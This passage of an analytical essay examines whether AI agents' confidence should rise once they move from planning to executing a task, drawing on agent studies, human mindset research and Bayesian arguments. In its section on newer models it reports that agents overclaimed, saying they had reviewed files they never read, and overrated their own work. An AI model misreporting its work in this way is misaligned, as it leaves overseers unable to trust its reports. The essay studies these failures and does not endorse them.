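An average over a whole run could hide what happens when an agent takes a consequential step. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) studied this with a chess variant. Each player's king starts as the royal piece, but the player can secretly transfer that status to another piece during the game. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

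Joshi then looked at captures where the model had estimated at least a 50% chance that it was taking the royal piece. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right in 1 of 62. Four other model configurations were right between 14% and 50% of the time, but each made only 8 to 24 such captures.

These numbers are weaker evidence against the model than they seem. Captures are a biased sample, because pieces that a player can capture are less likely than others to be the royal one. The task may also have been close to impossible. Once the royal piece could move, none of the predictors that Joshi tested reliably beat giving every piece the same probability, including one with access to the game's internal state. That difficulty would explain why the model couldn't locate the piece, but it doesn't justify rating its guesses as probably correct.

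The model's beliefs about where the royal piece was often had little to do with its moves. When it named at least two possible locations, about three-quarters of its captures took a piece it had not named. In one game it gave a 70% chance that the royal piece was on one square and 20% that it was on another, then captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was the royal one, and the model won.

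Flash-Lite's estimates were also worse than equal probabilities on ordinary turns, though they were much worse at captures. So the study is a good reason not to let an agent act unsupervised just because it reports high confidence. The study doesn't show that deciding to act made the model more confident, because the model gave its move and its probabilities in the same response.

### Measurements on newer models

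Newer models have replaced all the models tested in the two coding studies, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents. Later studies cover models from mid and late 2026, but most measure confidence at only one or two of the three stages (before, during and after a task).

In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then scored their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored their work about 20 points too high on average, often giving it a score near 80 when the real score was much lower. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored its work too high, but Opus 5 mostly scored its work too low.

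Opus 5's actual scores averaged about 97%, which leaves almost no room for overconfidence, so its result may not reflect better self-knowledge. An agent that always predicts a score of 80% will be overconfident when it scores 60% and underconfident when it scores 97%. As agents improve, their overconfidence on a given set of tasks may therefore shrink even if they get no better at judging their work.

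Reviewing has not become reliable either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often ten models, acting as reviewers, accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong work and rejected 8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was stricter but, as with GPT's bug-finding reviews, no better at telling wrong work from correct work. It accepted 40% of the wrong work and rejected 58% of the correct work, so it accepted both at nearly the same rate.

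An agent's final report can also be wrong about what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent did not read all the files. In 80% of those runs, its final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. The agents weren't asked for a probability, so this doesn't measure their confidence, but a company that reads only the final response would be misled in much the same way.

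Three other studies tracked agents' confidence throughout a task. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence grew in all four set-ups, one of which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. On simulated household tasks, an agent built on the small model Qwen3.5-9B was 12 points underconfident during the first ten steps and 42 points overconfident during the last ten.

The late figures include only runs that were still going, most of which were failing, so they support the human pattern less strongly than they appear to. Suppose an agent's estimated chance of success is 50% at every step of 100 runs, and half of the runs succeed. If 40 of the successes finish early, only 10 of the remaining 60 runs will succeed. The agent's estimate is correct for the full set of 100 runs but about 33 points too high for the remaining 60.

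The agent in this example still made a mistake, because it should have realised that a long run is a bad sign. In the household tasks, a formula based only on the step number gave better forecasts than the agents did. This mistake is a failure to use evidence and doesn't require a change of mindset. Throughout the run, the Qwen agent was also underconfident about whether its individual steps were correct, which would be strange if execution had made it more optimistic in general.

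Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, avoided the problem by comparing runs at the same fraction of their length. They had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) answer difficult research questions, most of them by searching the web. Average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, while only about 31% of the answers were right. As in Barkan's study, the agents doing the work gave the estimates, but here their confidence fell. So the two coding studies can't differ just because agents grow more confident in their own work while observers grow less confident.

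Halfway through, confidence also barely predicted which answers would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.60, compared with 0.85 by the end. Li and colleagues think this is because the agents often dropped the leads that their earlier confidence referred to. Halfway confidence was more informative on command-line tasks, where early actions have lasting effects, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 depending on the model.

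The most recent study, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also covers confidence before, during and after a task. It gave eight models 100 tasks in simulated rooms, such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but not the strongest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The simulation sometimes made an action fail or undid earlier progress, for example by making the agent drop the mop.

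Before starting and at every step, the agents listed which of the task's requirements they expected to have met by the end. During the run, they also listed those they had met so far. At first, they expected to meet nearly all the requirements. These forecasts fell and became more accurate during the run, but were still too high at the end. Meanwhile, the agents' reports of their current progress became less accurate, and late in the run they overestimated how much they had done by 11 to 22 points.

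An agent can therefore become more realistic about the outcome while becoming less realistic about its progress, so asking whether its confidence rises or falls is too vague. Execution may not have made the agents more optimistic about progress, since progress also becomes harder to judge. At the start, an agent that reports having done nothing is usually right. Later, it has to track which requirements it has met and which of those are no longer met.

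When an agent wrongly believed that its last action had helped, it also usually became more confident in its forecast, though by less than when the action really had helped. In one run, the simulation made the agent drop some bread. The agent noticed that its hand was empty and concluded that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor.

### How to separate phase from evidence

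None of these studies shows whether moving from planning to execution changes an agent's confidence by itself, because agents that have started work have also learned more. The closest evidence comes from the bug-finding review, where reviewers told to look for bugs were 13 to 15 points less confident than other reviewers who started with the same patch. This suggests that instructions can put a model into something like a mindset. But the bug-finding reviewers took nearly twice as many steps, so they probably gathered more evidence, and neither set of instructions was about deciding or executing.

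Barkan's contract experiment could have tested how making a decision affects confidence if the researchers had asked the model for a second estimate right after it accepted a contract, much like interviewing bettors just before and just after they bet.

Researchers can run a better experiment because they can copy an agent, which they can't do with a person. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko already copied finished sessions to ask the same agent about its work under different conditions. In the migration example, a researcher could copy the agent on Friday, after it has read the code but before it has accepted the job. The researcher would tell one copy that it is still deciding whether to take the job, and the other that it has taken the job and should begin. Before either copy did anything else, the researcher would ask both how likely the migration is to pass a fixed set of checks if they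 attempt it.

The researcher should tell both copies that a coin toss determined which message each copy got. Otherwise, the agent might infer from being given the job that someone thinks it can succeed. A third copy should receive a neutral message of similar length. Without it, the researcher couldn't tell whether execution raises confidence or deliberation lowers it, which was also hard to tell in several of the human experiments.

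To test which estimate is more accurate, the researcher would then let, say, 20 fresh copies attempt the migration from the same starting point. If the deciding copy's estimate is 70%, the executing copy's is 80% and 13 of the 20 attempts (65%) succeed, the deciding copy's estimate is closer. The researcher should not show the fresh copies any of the estimates, because stating a probability might affect how an agent works.

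The same method would work in the middle of a run. On Saturday, when the new database rejects several thousand rows, one copy could be reviewing whether to continue while another carries on with the plan. A separate agent could read the same record and answer the same question, which would help explain why the two coding studies disagree. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to forecast their own outcomes and compared successful and failed attempts at the same step of the same task. The researcher could also use this comparison, which prevents differences in difficulty or run length from being mistaken for self-knowledge.

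A first version would take little work, since the researcher would only need to ask the copies a question to detect a difference between them. If executing copies were 5 points more confident on average, and the difference varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 70 tasks would give the researcher an 80% chance of detecting it.

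## The case for more confidence during execution

If agents give higher estimates when executing than when deciding, developers will have to choose whether to correct the difference or encourage it. Many people would encourage it. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, told 80 people online about characters such as Jane, who had just invested in a new business, gave them her true chance of success, and asked what she should think it was. When Jane had important decisions to base on the number, people recommended about 2 points more than the truth, a difference that was not statistically significant. When she needed motivation to work hard, they recommended 8 points more. In a second version, where people estimated the true chance themselves, the figures were 3 and 13 points.

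Armor, Massey and Sackett found in 2008 that people recommended optimism even for characters who had not yet committed to a decision, though less than for those who had. People also recommended less optimism when the character had little control over the outcome. Tenney and colleagues thought these scenarios failed to separate making a decision from carrying it out. For example, a patient who has not decided on surgery faces a long recovery with either treatment, so people may have been recommending optimism for the recovery.

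The argument behind this advice has four premises:

1. Confidence makes an agent try harder and persist for longer.
2. Effort and persistence make success more likely.
3. The gain is larger than the cost of acting on a wrong estimate.
4. All this is as true of AI agents as of people.

If they all hold, our migration agent should report 70% confidence on Friday, when the company is deciding whether to go ahead, and actually be more confident than that on Saturday, when the new database rejects several thousand rows and the agent can either write a fix or give up.

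### Confidence and persistence

Brandstätter and Frank (2002) gave people a difficult puzzle, and those in an implemental mindset kept at it for longer than those in a deliberative one. In a second study, described by Achtziger and Gollwitzer, the implemental group gave up sooner once the task seemed impossible or carrying on became unpleasant. Optimism doesn't easily explain both results, because an optimist should take longer to conclude that a task is impossible. People in an implemental mindset may instead pay closer attention to how the work is going. In an earlier experiment by Beckmann and Gollwitzer, people in that mindset gave priority to information about what they were doing, even when it went against their decision.

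Pösl (1994) found that mindset affected persistence only when a goal was attractive but unlikely, or likely but not very attractive. When a goal was both attractive and likely, or neither, planners and deliberators persisted equally. So extra confidence may matter mainly in doubtful cases, where an accurate estimate is also most useful.

The implemental mindset can also speed people up. Brandstätter, Giesinger and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, found that planners predicted earlier completion dates for their personal goals than deliberators did. In a second study, people had to return a report. Among those with little motivation to do so, planners both predicted an earlier date and returned the report earlier, so their predictions were no less accurate than the deliberators'. Mindset did not affect the predictions of highly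 motivated people.

Planning exercises change people's attention and motivation as well as their confidence, so these studies can't show that confidence caused the results. Tenney and colleagues changed confidence more directly. They had 310 people look for Waldo, a cartoon character hidden in crowded pictures, and gave everyone the same made-up score after a short practice. They told half of them that this score showed high skill and that they would probably beat 75% of test-takers. They told the rest that they would probably finish in the bottom 25%. On the real test of 12 pictures, the first group searched for an average of 15.0 minutes and the second for 12.4.

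This is good evidence that confidence makes people persist, though perhaps not for long. Achtziger and Gollwitzer warn that the effects of a mindset exercise weaken with time, so a boost on Friday evening might be gone by Sunday's switch. In one experiment, however, continuous feedback on performance seemed to sustain the effects.

### What the extra effort achieves

The confident group spent about 20% more time looking for Waldo but found him only 5% more often, in an average of 5.57 pictures instead of 5.29. That difference could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 0.8 pictures.

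Tenney and colleagues ran similar experiments on guessing strangers' ages from photographs and on mathematics. Each time, they raised some people's expectations and lowered others', and asked a separate group of observers to predict the results. The table shows the confident group's lead over the unconfident one, in percentage points.

| Test | Lead in their own expected scores | Lead that observers predicted | Actual lead |
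|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Mathematics, online | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Mathematics, online, second experiment | 16 | 15 | −7 |
| Mathematics, in person | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| Finding Waldo | not comparable | 17 | 2 |

The unconfident group's better performance in the second mathematics experiment was probably due to chance, because the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for practice test scores. No other difference in performance was significant.

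Armor and Taylor (2003), in *The Effects of Mindset on Behavior*, reached the opposite conclusion. Before a scavenger hunt on campus, some participants weighed the merits of taking part, while others imagined carrying out a plan to complete the hunt. Those who weighed the merits expected to do worse, and did. A mediation analysis, which tests whether a third factor accounts for the link between two others, suggested that the planners did better because they were more optimistic and believed more in their own abilities.

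But the planners had thought through a plan for the hunt itself. A good plan could make people more confident and also help them find things, even if the confidence contributed nothing. Armor and Taylor randomized the exercises but not people's confidence, so a mediation analysis can't show whether the confidence helped. Tenney's experiments avoid this problem because the two groups differed only in the feedback they got. *Preferred Difficulty and Subjective Probability in Different Action Phases* is also evidence against a general benefit from confidence, since its more optimistic group performed no better.

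Short tests may miss the benefits of confidence. Bortolotti (2018) argues in *Optimism, Agency, and Success* that optimistic beliefs help people reach their goals when those beliefs sustain motivation through setbacks, and that even very unrealistic beliefs can do this. Her main example is romantic relationships. In research by Murray and colleagues, people who idealised their partners had happier and more stable relationships, partly because the partners became more like the idealised image.

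A database will not improve because an agent thinks well of it. The same research found that people reinterpreted their partner's faults as strengths, for example by seeing stubbornness as integrity. An agent that did this might treat the rejected rows as a sign that the new system's checks are working well. Bortolotti also describes students with inflated beliefs about their academic ability, who felt better than their peers at first but got no better grades and gradually lost interest in their studies.

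Effort clearly helps with some tasks, and an agent can't finish a migration without writing the necessary fixes. But there is only weak evidence that confidence improves people's results, whether by increasing their effort or in some other way.

### Weighing the gain against the cost

Keller and Gollwitzer tested whether mindset affects the risks people take. Their 75 participants pumped up 20 balloons on a screen. Each pump added five cents to a balloon's value, but the balloon could burst at any time and lose all its value. People could stop pumping whenever they liked and keep the money.

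On the balloons they saved, planners averaged 46 pumps and deliberators 38. Planners also burst more balloons (9.0 compared with 7.4). Multiplying these averages suggests that planners banked about €25.40 and deliberators €23.80. The real difference was probably smaller, because people who pump more also save fewer balloons, and the planners varied more in how much they pumped.

This is weaker evidence for optimism than it looks, because a control group that did neither exercise also pumped 46 times. Deliberating had made people more cautious, and planning had made no difference. The extra pumping also earned more money only because of how the researchers had set up the balloons. The balloons could take 59 pumps on average, which was also the most profitable place to stop, so nearly everyone was too cautious. With weaker balloons, the planners would have lost money. According to Keller and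 Gollwitzer, people tend to stop too early in this task even when someone tells them the best strategy, but an agent that knew the strategy could just stop at 59.

In a ring-toss game that Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe, planners earned more than deliberators. They started at a moderate distance from the peg and moved further away as they grew more confident in their skill, while deliberators stayed at a moderate distance throughout. The planners' confidence grew as they saw their own hits and misses, so this is a better argument for learning from results than for optimism without evidence.

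Economists have worked out when a false belief in oneself could be worth having. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, consider people who give too little weight to the future when it is time to work. Suppose finishing a thesis is worth 100 to a student, the work would cost her 40, and she has a 60% chance of finishing if she does it. In advance, she wants to do the work, since 0.6 × 100 = 60 is more than 40. But when the time comes, she counts future benefits at only half their value, so the work seems to be worth 30 and she gives up. She would keep going if she believed her chance $p$ was high enough that

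$$0.5 \times p \times 100 > 40,$$

which means above 80%. Believing this falsely would gain her 20 on average. If her real chance were 30%, though, the same belief would lose her 10. The false belief helps only because it offsets her impatience, and an agent that did not undervalue the future would carry on at 60% anyway.

*Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (Compte and Postlewaite, 2004) instead assumes that confidence directly improves performance. In a simplified example, an agent is offered jobs that pay $100 if they succeed. Each job costs between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and the agent takes every job it expects to profit from. Its normal chance of success is 60%, and every 10 percentage points of extra confidence while working raise its actual chance by 2 points.

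| Belief when choosing | Belief when working | Real chance | Takes jobs costing up to | Average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | $60 | $18.00 |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | $80 | $19.20 |
| 100% | 100% | 68% | $100 | $18.00 |
| 64% | 80% | 64% | $64 | $20.48 |

A slightly overconfident agent does better here than an accurate one, because it performs better on every job and the bad jobs it accepts are only slightly bad. An agent that is too overconfident accepts so many bad jobs that the benefit disappears. The agent in the last row does best because it is realistic when choosing jobs and overconfident when working on them. This result supports holding different confidence levels when planning and when executing.

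The agent in this example makes no more decisions once it has taken a job, but a real agent makes its most consequential decisions during execution. Suppose that switching the live site to the new database gains the company 1 if it works and loses it 3 if it fails. The switch is worth making only if it has at least a 75% chance of working. An agent that believes on Sunday that the chance is 80%, when it is really 64%, will go ahead at an average loss of 3 × 0.36 − 0.64 = 0.44, even if its estimates on Friday were accurate.

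People also face large decisions after committing themselves. *Mindset Theory of Action Phases and If-Then Planning* (Keller, Bieleke and Gollwitzer, 2019) describes research by Johnson and Tierney showing that public confidence in victory typically rises just as a war begins, without new information to justify it. It also cites a survey of 232 IT employees at large companies, in which an implemental mindset was associated with excessive optimism about an information systems project. Neither study weighs the harms of this optimism against its benefits, but both concern situations where someone may still need to stop the war or the project.

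### Beliefs that make themselves true

Confidence may sometimes affect success so strongly that the belief in success comes true. In 1882, William James gave the example of a mountain climber who has to make a dangerous leap and is more likely to manage it if he believes he can.

Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time when its confidence is below one half and 70% of the time when it is above. If $c$ is its confidence and $s(c)$ its success rate, then

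$$s(c) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if } c < 0.5 \\ 0.7 & \text{if } c > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The agent is calibrated when its chance of success equals its confidence, $s(c) = c$, which is true at both 0.2 and 0.7. An agent with 70% confidence succeeds more often than one with 20%, and its confidence is just as accurate. Raising its confidence further, to 90%, would make it overconfident without making it any more successful.

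This case also gives no reason for confidence to differ between planning and execution. If the agent knows on Friday that it will work confidently on Saturday, its Friday estimate of its chance of success should already be 70%.

In the job example, by contrast, an agent that believes its chance of success is 80% succeeds 64% of the time, and only a belief of 60% matches the resulting success rate. The agent can benefit from extra confidence only by being wrong. Most people seem to think optimism works like this. When Tenney and colleagues asked what would happen if a character with a 70% chance of success and some control over the outcome believed the chance was 85%, the average answer was that the real chance would rise to about 73%.

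A developer could find out which case applies by giving copies of an agent different forecasts for the same task and comparing how often they succeed. If the success rate jumped at some level of confidence, the developer could start the agent above that level and still require an honest estimate.

### Does an AI agent's effort depend on its confidence?

People who expect to fail may get discouraged and stop. It is unknown whether a language model's stated probability of success similarly affects how hard it works. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, models' estimates predicted which jobs they accepted, but the researchers did not test whether more confident models worked harder. An inflated estimate might therefore lead an agent to take bad risks without making it work any harder.

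Agents do sometimes stop too early, as when they left files unread in the Tara Research Team's study. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models increasingly difficult puzzles. The models reasoned longer as the puzzles got harder, but near the point where they began to fail, they reasoned less, even though they had room to continue. This resembles discouragement, but stopping may sometimes have been sensible, because the hardest puzzles required very long lists of moves. A model can also stop early for reasons unrelated to its estimated chance of success.

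*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported better scores after adding lines to prompts, some of which urged the model to believe in its abilities. The models it tested are now very old. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) later tested threats and offers of payment on difficult questions and found no consistent benefit. We can't tell from either result whether the prompts changed the models' confidence. A line such as "believe in your abilities" might work simply because it resembles text that comes before careful answers.

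Developers can also make agents persist more directly, by telling them to. In its 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI recommended instructing agents to keep going until they had completely resolved the user's request, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. OpenAI reported that the three instructions together raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. It did not report a separate gain for persistence, so some of the improvement may have come from less guessing or better planning.

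The guide for GPT-5, from later that year, included instructions for making an agent more or less persistent. To make it more persistent, developers could tell it to choose the most reasonable approach and continue when it was uncertain, rather than hand the task back. To make it less persistent, they could limit the number of tool calls. They could also adjust a separate setting for how much the model reasons.

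None of these instructions requires the agent to raise its estimate of success. The student in Bénabou and Tirole's example needs a false belief because she can't simply decide how persistent to be, but a developer can set an agent's persistence.

Doubt can also make a model work harder. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop reasoning, so that it would continue. This often led the model to recheck its answer, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50% to 57%.

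OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1 also told agents to stop only when they were sure they had solved the problem. Under that rule, an agent that becomes sure too easily will do less work. On Sunday, a confident agent might stop as soon as the row counts match, while a more doubtful one might open a few orders and find the dates are wrong.

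## The case for one probability that follows the evidence

The case against raising an agent's confidence during execution is that its confidence in a claim should change only when it gets evidence about whether the claim is true. Accepting a task isn't normally evidence that the task will succeed, so if our migration agent estimated a 70% chance of success just before it took the job, its estimate should still be 70% just afterwards.

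Hathidara's target is for an agent's reported confidence at step $t$, written $c_t$, to match the probability of eventual success given $h_t$, the history of instructions, actions and results so far. The target has no separate term for whether the agent is planning or executing. The history includes the fact that the agent has started, but this should raise its confidence only if having started makes success more likely, given the rest of the history.

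### Today's credence and tomorrow's

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, Reflection, about how an agent should regard its own later opinions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states it as

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r,$$

where $Cr_0$ is the agent's credence now and $Cr_1$ its credence later. If the agent supposes that tomorrow it will give a claim a probability of $r$, then on that supposition it should give the claim a probability of $r$ today. It follows that its credence today should equal the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it is to have each one.

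The tests on the scratch database show how this works. We saw that they should move the agent from 70% to 87.5% if they pass and 25% if they fail. It expects them to pass with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Its expected credence after the tests is therefore

$$0.72 \times 0.875 + 0.28 \times 0.25 = 0.70,$$

the same as before them. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and write the property as $E[c_{t+1} \mid h_t] = c_t$.

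A rational agent can sometimes predict the direction of its next update, although people often summarise the martingale property as ruling this out. This agent can predict that its confidence will probably rise, because the tests will probably pass. But the likely rise is 17.5 points and the unlikely fall is 45, so they cancel out when weighted by probability. If a company's agent grows more confident in most runs, that alone doesn't show a fault. To check for one, the company would have to average the changes over all the runs, including those that went badly early.

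An agent whose confidence depends on whether it is planning or executing does break the rule. Suppose it says 50% on Friday and knows it will say 80% on Saturday morning, before any results arrive. If it thinks its evidence supports 80%, it should say so on Friday, and otherwise it shouldn't say 80% on Saturday either.

### A loss whatever happens

Such an agent will also accept trades that together are certain to lose money. Suppose a ticket pays its holder 1 if the migration succeeds. While planning, the agent gives success a 50% chance and sells a ticket for 0.5, a fair price by its own estimate. While executing, it gives success an 80% chance and buys the ticket back for 0.8, which again seems fair. The agent now owes nothing on the ticket and has lost 0.3 whether or not the migration succeeds.

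Philosophers call a set of trades like this a Dutch book. A coding agent can lose money the same way when it pays for protection instead of trading tickets. Suppose it can reserve a fallback server that will be worth 1 if the migration fails and nothing otherwise. On Friday, when it gives the migration a 50% chance of success, it pays 0.5 for the reservation. On Saturday, at 80%, it values the fallback at only 0.2 and cancels for a refund of 0.2. It has again lost 0.3, and it no longer has a fallback.

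The loss doesn't depend on the agent being sure to change its mind. Briggs describes a version with a side bet. If there is a 50% chance that the agent's credence will jump from 50% to 80%, a trader buys the ticket for 0.5, but the sale is void unless the jump happens. In the side bet, the trader pays the agent 0.15 if the jump happens, and the agent pays the trader 0.15 if it doesn't. If the agent's credence jumps, it loses 0.3 on the ticket and gains 0.15 on the side bet, for a net loss of 0.15. If not, the sale is void and the agent loses the same amount on the side bet.

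Some philosophers reply that an agent would see such trades coming and refuse the first one. But refusing could also leave the agent worse off. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 to the agent on Friday and costs only 0.4. If the agent expected to cancel on Saturday for 0.2, it would have to turn down this good deal.

### Good reasons for a credence to change at the start of work

An agent's confidence can still rise when work begins without the rise being a mistake. One reason is that the decision to go ahead removes the chance that nobody will try. On Friday morning, there might be an 80% chance that the company will approve the migration, and a 70% chance that the migration will succeed if approved. Approval would then raise the chance of a working new database on Monday from 56% to 70%, even though the agent's estimate of success if the migration is attempted was 70% all along.

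An agent that has forgotten why it made the decision can also treat the decision as evidence. Agents often continue long tasks from a summary of their earlier work. If the summary records only that the agent accepted the job, and the agent knows it usually turns down bad jobs, it can infer that what it read in the code on Friday looked promising. An agent that still has its notes from Friday has already counted that evidence and shouldn't count it again.

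An agent can learn from the results of early steps, and sometimes even from the absence of trouble. If half of all failing migrations break down by noon on Saturday, one that is still running at noon has a 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82%, chance of succeeding, up from 70%. In other kinds of work, failing runs take longer than successful ones, so a long run is a bad sign. The agent's conclusion should therefore depend on when failures usually show up.

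If confidence makes success more likely, that would be another reason, but the agent should already have allowed for this effect on Friday.

### What inflated confidence costs

In practice, an overconfident agent usually loses by persisting too long, not by trading tickets. Suppose the new database rejects some rows on Saturday and the agent has an idea for a fix. If the idea is workable, each try succeeds with probability 0.3; otherwise, every try fails. Success adds 10 points and each try subtracts 1.

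If the agent's credence that the approach is workable is $p$, one more try gains it on average

$$0.3 \times 10 \times p - 1 = 3p - 1,$$

which is positive only while $p$ is above one third. After each failure, the credence should fall to

$$p' = \frac{0.7p}{0.7p + (1 - p)}.$$

If the evidence supports a starting credence of 50%, one failure lowers it to 41.2% and a second to 32.9%. That is just below the cut-off, so the agent should stop after two failures. If the agent instead starts at 80% because it is executing, it will stop only after six failures.

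The four extra tries lose about 1.02 on average. After two failures, the actual chance that the approach is workable is 32.9%. If it is workable, the agent has a 76% chance of succeeding within four more tries and will use about 2.5 of them on average, for an average gain of 5.1. If it isn't, the agent will lose 4. Measured from the first try, the agent that starts at 50% makes an average profit of 0.70, while the one that starts at 80% makes an average loss of 0.06, so the inflated credence eliminates the whole value of trying.

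However, the overconfident agent succeeds more often (44% compared with 26%). It would score higher on a benchmark that counts solved tasks and ignores the cost of failed tries, which may be part of why optimism looks attractive. When tries cost little, an agent should persist, but it doesn't need a false belief to do so. If each try cost 0.3, the cut-off would drop to 10%, and the agent that started at 50% would keep going until it had failed seven times.

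### A raised level and slowed updating

An agent could also persist too long because it gives too little weight to failures. Suppose it starts at 50%, as it should, but treats each failure as only a third as informative as it is. Each failure then multiplies its odds that the approach is workable by $0.7^{1/3} \approx 0.89$ instead of 0.7. This agent also stops after six failures.

| Failures so far | Accurate agent | Starts too high | Discounts failures |
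|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 73.7% | 47.0% |
| 2 | 32.9% (stops) | 66.2% | 44.1% |
| 3 | | 57.8% | 41.2% |
| 4 | | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| 5 | | 40.2% | 35.6% |
| 6 | | 32.0% (stops) | 32.9% (stops) |

Both faulty agents behave identically here, but they would differ at higher stakes. If success were worth 100, the cut-off would be one in thirty, and the accurate agent would stop after 10 failures. The agent that starts too high would stop after 14, and the agent that discounts failures would stop after 29. Starting too high adds about four tries whatever the stakes, whereas discounting failures roughly triples the number of tries. Discounting failures is therefore the more dangerous fault on tasks where an agent has good reason to be patient.

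Discounting failures is also harder to detect than starting too high. If the company asks for an estimate before the first try, an agent that starts too high will give the wrong answer, but one that discounts failures will give the right one. Someone has to give the agent bad news and see how far its estimate moves. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a belief's content, which a model's current answers show, and its weight, which only an update reveals. A developer can set a model's belief by showing it outcomes, giving it a summary, telling it a rate or altering its internal activations. These methods can produce the same prediction now but different predictions after new evidence. So a developer who tells an agent it has an 80% chance, to raise its confidence, can't assume it will respond to failures as if it had worked out the 80% itself.

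Some evidence suggests that models update their beliefs too little late in long interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 70B's belief updates in repeated games with the updates that Bayes' rule required. The model's updates were about the right size early in the games but too small later. The model is old and a game is not a coding task, but an agent that did this would respond least to new evidence late in a run, after it had done most of the work.

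### Choosing the best-looking plan

An agent that has just chosen a plan often has reason to be less confident in it. Suppose it compares three plans that each have a 50% chance of success. Its estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is usually one it has overrated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, calculated how large this effect can be. In their simplest case, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options have the same true value and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. For the three plans, the error is 8.5 points, so the agent will expect a 58.5% chance of success from a plan whose true chance is 50%. With ten equally good plans, the error would be about 15 points, which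 matters for agents that draft many plans and carry out one.

The curse is weaker when some plans really are better than others, because the plan that looks best is then more likely to be the best. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures for such cases, but this pattern remained.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what the agent would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If the true chances of success for plans of this kind average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the agent's errors are equally large, it should move each estimate halfway to 50%. An estimate of 62% would then become 56%.

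An agent that makes this correction while choosing a plan needs no further correction when it commits to one. An agent that hasn't made it should lower its estimate for the chosen plan, whereas an implemental mindset would raise it. If execution added 10 points to the uncorrected estimate of 58.5%, the agent would put the chance of success at 68.5% when it is actually 50%.

### Agents that expect to be wrong

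Reflection has well-known counterexamples. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, then under Reflection you should already be 99% sure you can fly, which is absurd. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that his critics' examples mostly resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement.

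An AI agent might be in this position. If developers have trained it to become more optimistic during execution, and it knows this, should it raise its estimate on Friday to match Saturday's? Briggs's answer is that it should correct for the distortion. If the agent expects a later credence of $r$ to be too high by $D_r$, given the evidence it will then have, its credence now should satisfy

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r.$$

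Suppose an agent expects on Friday that it will say 80% on Saturday, when its evidence supports only 50%. It should subtract the 30 points of distortion and say 50% on Friday. If it expects to become certain whenever the tests pass, but passing supports only 87.5%, it should subtract 12.5 points from the later 100%. When the expected distortion is zero, the formula reduces to Reflection.

The Friday agent can still lose money on tickets, since it will sell at 0.5 and buy at 0.8. But Briggs argues that the loss exposes a different kind of fault in each agent. The Friday agent has "self-doubt", meaning it suspects that it will later respond badly to its evidence, which can be reasonable. Raising its Friday estimate to avoid the loss would be like believing in advance that it can fly. The fault lies in the unsupported jump on Saturday. So the counterexamples show that an agent needn't trust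 a distorted future self, and they give developers no reason to build in the distortion.

Briggs also accepts a less comfortable consequence of the principle. A scientist at a small university thinks she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, for good reasons. If she expects those reasons to be sound, she should be doubtful now. Likewise, an agent that knows its migrations usually run into serious trouble by Saturday should say so on Friday, even if it has found nothing wrong yet. Briggs allows that the scientist might have practical reasons to be more confident, perhaps because her career depends on it. The argument from evidence doesn't refute this case for optimism, which the previous section described. It shows only that such confidence would be inaccurate, and the stopping example shows one way inaccuracy can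 do more harm than good.

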